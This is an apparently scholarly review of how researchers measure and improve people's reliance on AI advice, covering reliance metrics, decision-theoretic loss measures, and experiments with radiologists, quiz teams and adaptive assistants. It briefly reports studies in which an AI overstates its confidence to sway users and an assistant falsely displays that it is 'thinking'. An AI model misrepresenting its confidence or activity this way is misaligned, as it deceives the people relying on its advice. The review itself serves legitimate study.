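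Researchers who take the traditional view measure reliance using only the advice and the final answer. A right final answer always counts as appropriate reliance. A wrong one counts as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and as under-reliance if the advice was right. So a person who never reads the advice still gets credit for appropriate reliance whenever her own answer is right.

This way of counting can also identify the wrong problem. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions. A person working alone gets 60 right and an AI gets 80 right. Both are right on 55 questions and both are wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 30, and the AI is right on 25 of those. The person then sees the AI's advice and follows it in 60% of the disagreements, whether or not it is right. She gets 72 right and 28 wrong. In 18 of her mistakes the advice was wrong, and in 10 she rejected right advice, so on the traditional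 view her main problem is over-reliance. Yet she would have scored 80 if she had followed the AI every time. Fifteen of those 18 mistakes were on the questions that both got wrong, so she had already made them before she saw any advice.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed the advice too little. But when the researchers counted the mistakes, they found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice.

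Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view in 2023 to deal with this overlap between human and AI mistakes. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, nobody can infer reliance from such a case, because the person would give the same answer whether she followed the advice or ignored it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues calculate from the remaining cases:

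- *Relative AI reliance* = cases in which the first answer was wrong, the advice was right and the user switched ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* = cases in which the first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the user held firm ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

In the example, the person switched in 15 of the 25 cases in which she should have, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. She kept her own answer in two of the five cases in which she should have, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. The two ratios add up to 100%, as they do for anyone who follows the AI equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who follows it in 90% of disagreements, regardless of whether it is right, scores 90% and 10%. A total above 100% means that the person follows right advice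 more often than wrong advice, so she can to some extent tell them apart.

A single overall score hides this difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But people became more willing to follow the advice in general, and there was no evidence that the explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

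Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who proposed the dominance view, compare odds instead of shares. Their measure of *automation bias* divides the odds that a person gives up a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that she keeps it, with both odds taken over all the cases in the experiment. In the example she gave up three right answers and kept two, so the measure is (3/97) ÷ (2/98), or about 1.5. A value above 1 means people gave up right answers for wrong advice more often than they kept them. A matching measure covers reluctance to accept right advice. She refused right advice 10 times and accepted it 15 times, so this measure is (10/90) ÷ (15/85), or about 0.63.

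Researchers haven't settled on one view. Raees and Papangelis found the traditional view in ten experiments, the appropriateness view in ten and the dominance view in two. "Over-reliance" can therefore refer to quite different events in different experiments, so readers comparing experiments have to check how each one defined it.

Although leaving out the cases of agreement solves one problem, it can miss ways the advice changed what people did. If the woman already thinks that the two drugs are safe together and the chatbot agrees, she gets no label on the appropriateness view, because the advice didn't change her answer. But without the advice she might have phoned a pharmacist. Many people also consult a chatbot because they have no idea what the answer is. In an experiment they have to guess first, and a forced guess isn't a good record of what they would have done without the chatbot,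 since they might have looked elsewhere or gone without the medicine.

### How many points does bad reliance cost?

The two ratios don't reveal how well anyone could have done with the same information, or how much each mistake cost. Guo and colleagues answer both questions with statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. They imagine a decision-maker who sees her own answer and the AI's and then chooses which to follow. Her *reliance level* is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

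γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own first answer)

They then compare her with an imaginary *rational decision-maker*, who knows how often she and the AI are right in each recognisable kind of case and always makes the choice with the higher expected score.

In another invented example, a hospital pharmacist and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a patient's drugs interact dangerously. They agree on 60 questions and are right on all of them. They disagree on the other 40, which fall into two kinds that the pharmacist can recognise. Thirty concern patients who take a dozen or more drugs, where he tends to overlook a pair, and the AI is right on 27. Ten concern drugs released after the AI's training ended, and the AI is right on only two. Each correct answer earns one point.

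If the pharmacist always keeps his own answer, he scores 60 + 3 + 8 = 71. If he always follows the AI, he scores 60 + 27 + 2 = 89. The higher score, 89, is the *rational baseline*, the most anyone could expect without looking at the individual case. The *rational benchmark* is the best score for someone who does look. He follows the AI on the long drug lists, keeps his own answer on the new drugs, and scores 60 + 27 + 8 = 95. He follows the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 75%. The six-point difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the *value of rational complementation*, or what the pharmacist and the AI can gain by working together.

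Now suppose he follows the AI in half of each kind, perhaps by alternating between its answer and his own. On the 15 long lists where he follows it, the AI is right 13.5 times on average, and on the other 15 he is right 1.5 times. On the new drugs, following the AI five times gives him one right answer, and keeping his own answer five times gives him four. His total is 60 + 13.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 4 = 80, which is 15 points below the benchmark.

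Guo and colleagues divide such a loss into two parts. They ask how well a rational decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the pharmacist does, in 20 of the 40 disagreements. She would follow it on 20 of the long drug lists, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and get 18 right. She would keep the pharmacist's answers on the other ten lists, getting one right, and on the new drugs, getting eight right. Her score is 60 + 18 + 1 + 8 = 87. The eight points between 95 and 87 are the *reliance loss*, which he incurs by following the AI too seldom. The seven points between 87 and 80 are the *discrimination loss*, which he incurs by following it in the wrong cases.

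Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the value of complementation, which makes experiments with different tasks easier to compare. Here that gives 8/6, or about 1.33, and 7/6, or about 1.17. Their sum is 2.5, so the pharmacist fell short of the best score by 2.5 times the amount that teamwork could have added. He would have scored nine points higher by following the AI every time.

The same 100 questions show how other habits would score.

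| How he treats the 40 disagreements | Reliance level | Score | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 71 | 0% | 100% | 24 | 0 |
| Follows it in half of each kind | 50% | 80 | 50% | 50% | 8 | 7 |
| Follows it in three quarters of each kind | 75% | 84.5 | 75% | 25% | 0 | 10.5 |
| Follows it on 20 long lists and no new drugs | 50% | 87 | 62% | 82% | 8 | 0 |
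| Always follows it | 100% | 89 | 100% | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| Follows it on all long lists and no new drugs | 75% | 95 | 93% | 73% | 0 | 0 |

A manager who tells the pharmacist to follow the AI more could recover the full eight points of reliance loss only if the pharmacist already chose the right cases. If he raised his reliance level from 50% to the ideal 75% but still couldn't tell the two kinds of case apart, he would gain only 4.5 points and would still do worse than someone who always follows the AI. A discrimination loss of zero doesn't prove skill, because a person who always follows the AI also has zero loss without choosing between cases.

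Even the best possible user scores below 100% on both ratios. He rejects two correct warnings about new drugs and accepts three wrong answers about long lists, because he can't tell in advance which ones are exceptions. On the traditional view, he over-relies three times and under-relies twice, although he makes the best choice available to him in all 40 cases. A researcher who treats 100% as the target will therefore fault users for errors they couldn't have foreseen.

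Measuring losses in points also gives little weight to reliance errors that barely affect the score. If the AI and the pharmacist were each right half the time in another kind of disagreement, he could follow the AI in all of those cases or none of them and expect the same score, so his reliance level there wouldn't matter.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues that used questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance far more. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped them little, but information about where it tends to fail could have helped more.

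### What could the person have known?

The pharmacist's benchmark is 95 only if he can tell the two kinds of case apart. If his screen doesn't show when a drug came out, and he doesn't know, the best he can do is follow the AI every time and score 89. The benchmark then equals the baseline, and he can gain nothing by using his own judgement. If he could also recognise each exception, he would score 100, because either he or the AI is right on every question. So how much of his loss counts as poor discrimination depends on how finely he could have sorted the cases.

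This is the reference-class problem again, and it affects real data. In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, every review is different. If researchers treat each review as its own kind, their imaginary decision-maker in effect knows all the answers, and the benchmark comes out too high. If they group similar reviews together, they lose some information, and the benchmark comes out too low. Guo and colleagues calculate both figures as upper and lower limits. For this experiment, they found that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. The AI was so much better than the participants that combining the two could not have helped much, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI work well together.

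Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers shouldn't call a decision flawed unless the person had enough information to make a better one. Taking an umbrella because the forecast predicts rain isn't a bad decision, even if the day turns out dry. Researchers should compare the decision with the best response to the forecast and tell the person how they will score it.

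The scoring matters because one mistake can be worse than another. Suppose the AI warns the pharmacist about a new drug that he thinks is safe, and such warnings are right only 20% of the time. If he loses one point for accepting a false warning and ten for ignoring a true one, he loses 0.8 points on average by accepting and two by ignoring. He should accept the warning even though it is probably wrong. A participant who doesn't know the penalties can't work that out, and if she guesses different penalties from those the researchers have in mind, she may look irrational when she isn't.

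Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which participants decide whether to book flights with the help of an AI that predicts delays. Participants learn that the AI is right 80% of the time and see its confidence in each prediction, but they aren't told how often flights are delayed. It is also unclear whether the confidence figure takes into account which answer the AI gave. This matters because an AI could be right about nearly all flights that leave on time and still predict delays poorly. Even a perfectly rational participant couldn't work out the chance of a delay from this information, so the study can't show that participants relied on the AI too much.

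Few published experiments meet this standard. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants in at least one group enough information to identify the best decision. The other 29 may still describe accurately what people did, but their claims about poor judgement are less well supported.

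When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the step that went wrong. The pharmacist might misjudge how often the AI is right in general, or he might overlook a drug's release date. He might also see the date but not lower his confidence in the AI enough, or lower it enough and then press the wrong button because he is tired. Hullman and colleagues call these *prior*, *receiver*, *updating* and *optimisation* losses. They caution that participants may also have misunderstood the task, which can look like any of the four.

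### When there is no answer key

All of these measures require somebody to know the right answer. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol objected in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers now apply calibrated trust to many decisions that have no such answer. They distinguish *small-world* problems, such as a lottery, in which the options and possible outcomes are known, from *large-world* problems, such as choosing a career, in which some options or outcomes are unknown or unknowable.

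In one hypothetical case, a hiker reaches a fork in the trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. It is in fact shorter, and she takes it. But the left path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. By the usual measures, her reliance was appropriate because she followed correct advice. But the advice was based only on distance, and she needed to get through the storm safely. She might have done better to wait for the weather to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker.

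Benk and Sokol think that trust calibration makes three assumptions that often fail in large worlds. Calibration requires a way to tell whether the AI's output is correct, which may not exist. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar point about personal and moral advice, for which there may be no single right answer. For example, if someone asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother, researchers can't mark its answer as right or wrong.

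It also requires a stable standard. A path's length won't change while the hiker talks to the tool, but her preferences might. Suppose a chatbot persuades a graduate that salary matters more than free time and then recommends the better-paid of two jobs. She may be satisfied with the advice, but she is judging it by a standard that the chatbot helped to change.

The remaining assumption is that the problem is fixed and the person only has to decide whether to accept the recommendation. Benk and Sokol point out that handing a decision to an adviser is only one strategy among many. A person can also follow a rule, take a small step and see what happens, or put the decision off. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people choose between these strategies and work out what their goals and options are.

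A defender of calibration can reply that the idea only needs a better definition. Guo and colleagues judge a user's choice by what she could have expected from each option, given what she knew, so they wouldn't call the hiker's choice bad merely because she got hurt. Hullman and colleagues add that an experiment poses a decision problem whenever the participants face uncertainty and the researchers can score their decisions consistently, even if the researchers never describe it as one. Researchers need to identify the best decision before they can say that people failed to make it.

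Benk and Sokol answer that this reply assumes what they dispute. To calculate a rational benchmark, Guo and colleagues need to know how much each outcome is worth and how often it follows from each choice. The hiker knows neither, and part of her difficulty is thinking of the options at all. Benk and Sokol agree with Hullman and colleagues that many experiments leave the problem underspecified, but they object to treating every study outside this framework as mere description, because that would exclude the decisions they consider most interesting.

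They are right that a well-defined score can measure the wrong thing. But they propose judging a decision by how well the person represented her goals and whether she chose a suitable strategy, and they don't offer a way to score either. Without one, it would be hard to show that one AI system helps people decide better than another. They also accept that calibration is useful for small-world problems and object mainly to its use as a general-purpose standard, so the disagreement is narrower than their paper's title suggests.

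A large-world decision often contains small-world questions. Whether verapamil interacts with Paxlovid has a known answer, so researchers can measure how well people rely on a chatbot for such questions. But Raees and Papangelis note that researchers developed these measures mainly for systems that offer a single recommendation to accept or reject. A chatbot writes several paragraphs, and the woman might believe its warning about her blood pressure but ignore its mistaken advice about the dose. What she should do about having Covid-19 is a larger question, which depends on how ill she is, what other treatments her doctor could offer and which risks she minds most. If she heeded a correct warning and didn't take the Paxlovid, the measures would count her as relying on the chatbot correctly, even if she never asked whether she could take something else.

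## How well do people judge when to follow AI advice?

People usually make better decisions with an AI adviser than without one. But they tend to do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better at the task. They lose accuracy both by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting right advice, and reducing one mistake often makes the other more common.

### Automation bias, aversion and appreciation

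In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task. Some students also had a computer that alerted them to events and recommended what to do. These students knew the gauges were always right and the computer was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer missed an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the computer. When its recommendation contradicted the gauges, they followed it about 65% of the time. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency of people to rely on an automated aid instead of checking the information themselves.

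In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported the opposite problem, which they called *algorithm aversion*. In their first experiment, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, then chose whether to stake a bonus on their own forecasts or on those of a more accurate statistical model. About two thirds of the participants who hadn't seen the model at work chose it, but only about a quarter of those who had seen its forecasts and the outcomes did, even though some had seen it beat their own forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a model faster than in a human forecaster after the same mistake.

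Then in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described *algorithm appreciation*. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them a piece of advice and let them guess again. Everyone saw the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards it:

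weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People gave advice an average weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. A weight of 45% means that someone who guesses 70 kg and sees advice of 80 kg settles on 74.5 kg.

These last two results conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants never learned whether the algorithm had been right, and most of Dietvorst's participants who hadn't seen the model's mistakes also chose it. The studies also differed in the alternative to the algorithm, which was strangers' judgment in Logg's and the participants' own judgment in Dietvorst's. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm shrank.

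Some people who seem averse to algorithms may be reluctant to hand over a decision to anyone. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments from 2020 to 2026, most of which gave participants' choices real consequences. In one, by Ivanova-Stenzel, participants underused both human and AI agents, even when the agents demonstrably outperformed them. In another, by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, feedback on performance made people rely on AI more, but few stopped wanting to stay in control.

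Whether people turn to AI also depends on the subject of the question. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 Colombian students 30 imaginary situations and asked whom they would consult. The students mostly picked AI for factual questions, such as the year the light bulb was invented, and people for social and moral ones. Students who had less trust in adults, peers and priests picked AI more often. This was a small study of hypothetical choices, but Irlenbusch describes a field experiment by Avery and colleagues that fits it. When job applicants learned that an AI would assess them, the share of women who completed their applications rose by about 30 percentage points relative to men. The women may just have expected worse from a human recruiter, without thinking the AI especially fair.

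People can also use AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In experiments by Hüholt and Szech, participants made moral choices that affected real donations, and they handed these choices to an AI more often than to another person. Feier and colleagues found that people punished someone less for a bad result if that person had delegated the task to a machine.

Irlenbusch concludes that people are neither generally averse to algorithms nor generally fond of them, and that reliance depends on context. That is true but of little use for prediction unless we know which parts of the context matter. The experiments suggest that people rely on AI more when they haven't seen it fail, when the question is factual, when the alternative is a stranger or someone they distrust, and when they want to share the blame. They rely on it less when the alternative is their own judgement. Experience seems able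 to either increase or reduce reliance. Dietvorst's participants were less willing to use a model after seeing its mistakes, but Filiz and colleagues found that feedback reduced aversion in forecasting tasks. Perhaps people need enough rounds to notice that their own mistakes are worse.

### Are two heads better than one?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI did alone and together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

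Across the experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The researchers suggested that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to follow advice about it. Someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one can't easily tell when the AI has misjudged a review.

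Results were also worse when people made a decision than when they created something, such as a text or an image, though far fewer experiments tested creative tasks. A writer can keep one good sentence from a poor AI draft, but someone deciding whether a review is fake has to accept or reject the AI's whole verdict.

The experiments in the meta-analysis show that putting a person in charge of a more accurate system usually lowers its accuracy, unless the person knows something the system doesn't. They don't show that combining people with AI must fail. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about recent chatbots.

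### Quiz players and their AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who did have such knowledge. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. The question writers aimed for questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone. Before each round or game, a team picked two of 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions most relevant here, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before settling on a final answer.

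The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers were right 81.7% of the time. An AI picked at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time, and someone who always knew which AI to believe would have scored 77.6%. These teams therefore did better than either the players or the AIs alone, unlike the average team in Vaccaro's meta-analysis.

Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7%. Their breakdown of these cases complicates the comparison.

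| First answer | What the AIs answered | Cases | Mistake | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | At least one offered the right answer, neither agreed with the team | 967 | Kept the wrong answer | 2.0% |
| Wrong | One offered the right answer, the other agreed with the team | 31 | Kept the wrong answer | 64.5% |
| Right | At least one agreed with the team | 604 | Gave up the right answer | 0.5% |
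| Right | Neither agreed with the team | 62 | Gave up the right answer | 12.9% |

In most of the cases behind the 1.7%, at least one AI supported the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to abandon it. When neither AI did, teams abandoned it about one time in eight, well above the 3.9% rate for missing right advice. The higher total for mistakes of the first kind, about 39 against 11, is therefore partly due to teams having many more chances to make them. The 3.9% also leaves out teams that switched to the wrong AI's answer. When a team didn't know the answer and only one of its AIs gave the right one, the team picked the right AI 83.3% of the time.

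In the second row, one AI repeated the team's mistake while the other had the right answer, and the team usually stuck to its mistake. There were only 31 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 79%, but even the low end is far above the 2.0% in the first row. These 31 cases account for about half of all the right advice that teams missed.

It is less clear what happened when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Gor and colleagues write that teams then gave up right answers more than 10% of the time. But in their breakdown, that figure comes from the 62 cases in which neither AI agreed with the team, and in those cases the two AIs may have given different wrong answers. In the 421 cases in which a team started with the right answer and the AIs agreed with each other, no team gave it up. Most of those shared answers were probably right, so this doesn't show that teams could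 resist a shared mistake. The case counts may also be unreliable, because they add up to 1,664, while the paper reports 1,440 decisions.

In another part of the game, the AIs could answer by themselves, and a wrong answer lost the team points. One AI heard a clue about a large-headed man in a top hat and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately silenced that AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing AIs, and teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they silenced an AI too late in 73% of cases, usually by a little, and too early in 18%, by almost ten questions on average. Teams seem to have lost too much trust in some AIs after a single absurd answer, much as Dietvorst would have predicted.

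### Professionals

Quiz players are experts, but they risk only losing a game. Doctors, managers and loan officers have more at stake, but it isn't obvious whether this makes them better at using AI advice.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

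Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists could also rely too little on AI. They showed radiologists an AI's predictions about chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. The two experiments are compatible because a radiologist can follow AI too readily in some cases and too reluctantly in others, and neither mistake will be visible in the average.

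Professionals may have good reasons to reject advice that is usually right. Logg and colleagues found that national security experts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, and made less accurate forecasts as a result. This could reflect overconfidence, but Irlenbusch describes a study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers avoided an algorithm because they felt more accountable for the consequences of following bad advice. If an employer blames workers for following wrong recommendations but not for ignoring right ones, workers are safer ignoring recommendations, even when this leads to worse decisions.

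Other studies in Irlenbusch's survey took place in real organisations. Kim and colleagues found that managers overrode an algorithm because of prior beliefs or conflicts of interest, and lost some of its accuracy by doing so. Kawaguchi found that conflicts of interest also kept retail workers from following an algorithm's advice. In Ghana, Awuah and colleagues found that a fully automatic system screened teachers better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading. In loan evaluation, by contrast, people improved on an algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had a lot of information with which to question them.

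Like the people in the bird experiment, the loan evaluators knew things that the AI didn't. The managers and the Ghanaian evaluators had the authority to overrule the advice but apparently no extra knowledge that justified doing so. Better judgement about AI wouldn't have helped the managers who had conflicts of interest, because accuracy wasn't their only goal.

### Which remedies improve discrimination?

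Making people more suspicious of AI advice reduces over-reliance, but it also leads them to reject more correct advice. Users need better discrimination, which is the ability to follow correct advice more often than wrong advice. A simple way to test this is to add the percentage of wrong advice people accept to the percentage of correct advice they reject. The total is 100% for someone who can't tell correct advice from wrong, however much advice they follow, so only better discrimination can lower it.

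Explanations often don't help people judge when to follow an AI's advice. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. In the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, two common types of explanation had no effect on appropriate reliance. One type compares the case with similar examples, and the other highlights the features that influenced the answer. Explanations that reason from a general rule to the case did better.

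Explanations may disappoint partly because people judge them by the wrong features. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AIs' explanations and tested which ones were associated with right answers and which ones with the answers that players chose. Players tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotation marks or resembled the wording of the question, although these features were weak signs that the answer was right. Understanding of the question, as rated by another AI model, was a much better sign but hardly predicted what players chose. Citing specific clues was the only feature that ranked near the top both as a sign of a right answer and as a predictor of players' choices.

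An explanation can help people tell good AI advice from bad if it makes mistakes easy to find. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's route substantially easier to check. A line drawn through a difficult maze does this because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A paragraph about why two drugs are safe together helps only if the reader can look up its claims.

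**Confidence displays** help people only to the extent that the confidence shown matches the AI's accuracy. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice and its confidence (high, medium or low), and answered again. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. Its confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on the other five.

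Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with accurate labels, but by only 2 with reversed labels. In both cases, people followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice, which helped them on some puzzles and hurt them on others. On the dominance view's odds-based measures, automation bias rose from 0.14 with accurate labels to 0.46 with reversed ones, and reluctance to accept right advice rose from 0.54 to 6.29. The last figure means that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted it when the AI seemed unsure.

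This is good evidence that people respond to confidence, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always had the same label, so the puzzles with accurate labels may have been the ones where advice helped most anyway. The labels were also unrealistically good or bad, since even a well-calibrated chatbot is sometimes confident and wrong. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust from case to case but didn't make their final decisions more accurate.

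Comparing confidence across systems is harder still. When the quiz teams used confidence scores to choose between conflicting answers, they were right 54.5% of the time. That covers only about 11 cases, but we would expect such a result if 90% from one AI means something different from 90% from another. Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou found in 2022 that an AI that overstated its confidence could make people more accurate. This can happen when people would otherwise ignore too much correct advice. Fregosi and colleagues warn that the same exaggeration could do harm where mistakes have serious consequences, and it would also be a form of deception.

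**Having users answer first** gives them something to compare the advice with. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. All three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People least liked the designs that helped most, which may be why few products use them. A fall in over-reliance doesn't by itself prove that people got better at telling good advice from bad, though Raees and Papangelis count such designs among those that improved appropriate reliance.

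In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants answered before they saw the advice, so most of the evidence on other remedies comes from people who also answered first. Outside a laboratory, hardly anyone writes down an answer before asking a chatbot, and people may rely on the chatbot's advice less carefully than participants do. Committing to an answer may also make it harder to give up. Quiz teams that were confident in a wrong first answer kept it in 16.9% of the cases where an AI could have corrected them, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure.

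**Second opinions** had mixed results. Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin (2024) found that people who always saw a second opinion beside the AI's advice accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI. Always showing a second opinion mostly made people rely on the AI less. When people could choose when to ask a peer, over-reliance sometimes fell without a matching rise in under-reliance. People who ask only when they are in doubt are already distinguishing between cases. The main risk, as the quiz teams show, is that a second opinion can repeat the user's own mistake and make it harder to correct.

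Asking a colleague is also less useful if the colleague has consulted the same AI. In an experiment that Irlenbusch describes, Fügener and colleagues found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but their judgements more alike, so combining many people's judgements brought less benefit.

Feedback on past answers can lead people to rely more on a good system. Dargnies and colleagues found that managers left more hiring decisions to a better algorithm after seeing how often they themselves were wrong. Explaining how the algorithm weighed each applicant's characteristics had no such effect. Feedback can also help people tell good advice from bad. The quiz players learned after each question whether they had been right. When the two AIs disagreed, players chose the right one 27.1% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75.0% by the end. Most people who ask a chatbot about drugs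 or the law never get such quick and clear feedback.

### Adapting to the user's trust

The same explanation may help someone who trusts an AI too little and harm someone who trusts it too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore tested an assistant that adapts its behaviour to the user's trust. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

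Doctors' trust in the AI strongly predicted whether they followed its advice. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These results suggest that doctors are most likely to accept wrong advice when their trust is high and to reject right advice when it is low. They don't alone prove that very high or very low trust impairs judgement, because a doctor who follows advice more often will accept more of both the right and the wrong diagnoses.

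When a user's trust fell below 5, the adaptive assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust rose above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. At low trust, the supporting explanations reduced the rejection of correct advice by 13 to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. At high trust, the counter-explanations reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 10 to 23%. The total of the two error rates fell in both cases, so the assistant did more than raise or lower reliance. Showing everyone the same explanations all the time helped less, and in the diagnosis task, constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse.

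Srinivasan and Thomason also tried slowing people down. When trust was high, a forced ten-second pause before the final answer reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a message saying that the AI was thinking, when it was doing no extra thinking, had little effect.

They then repeated the adaptive test with a real language model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, and two groups of 30 laypeople. The results cover problems where the user's first answer differed from the model's.

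| | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right advice rejected, at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total of both error rates, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Final answers correct, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A total of 83.5% isn't much better than the 100% of someone who can't tell right advice from wrong. Users got better at telling the two apart when the total dropped to 68.2%, though they still made many mistakes.

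Srinivasan and Thomason assigned people to the two assistants at random, but then compared only the moments when trust was low or high. This weakens the comparison, because the adaptive assistant may itself have changed who reached those moments and on which problems. In the tests with the simulated AI, results also mostly improved across all the problems on which user and AI initially disagreed, but by less.

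It would also be hard to build such an assistant outside an experiment, because users of ordinary chatbots don't rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from earlier interactions, but the estimates from their best method had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. Companies may also lack a business reason to give loyal users grounds to doubt the product, though they do have one to encourage distrustful users to accept more advice.

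### How far the results apply today

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. About half of the research teams acknowledged that recruiting laypeople for tasks outside their expertise was a limitation. Participants paid a few cents for a right answer about a stranger's symptoms also have less reason to think hard than a patient does. Even the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment earned only a $2 base payment plus 10 cents for each correct diagnosis. Raees, Khan and colleagues likewise conclude in another 2026 review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, that researchers have largely neglected realistic decisions.

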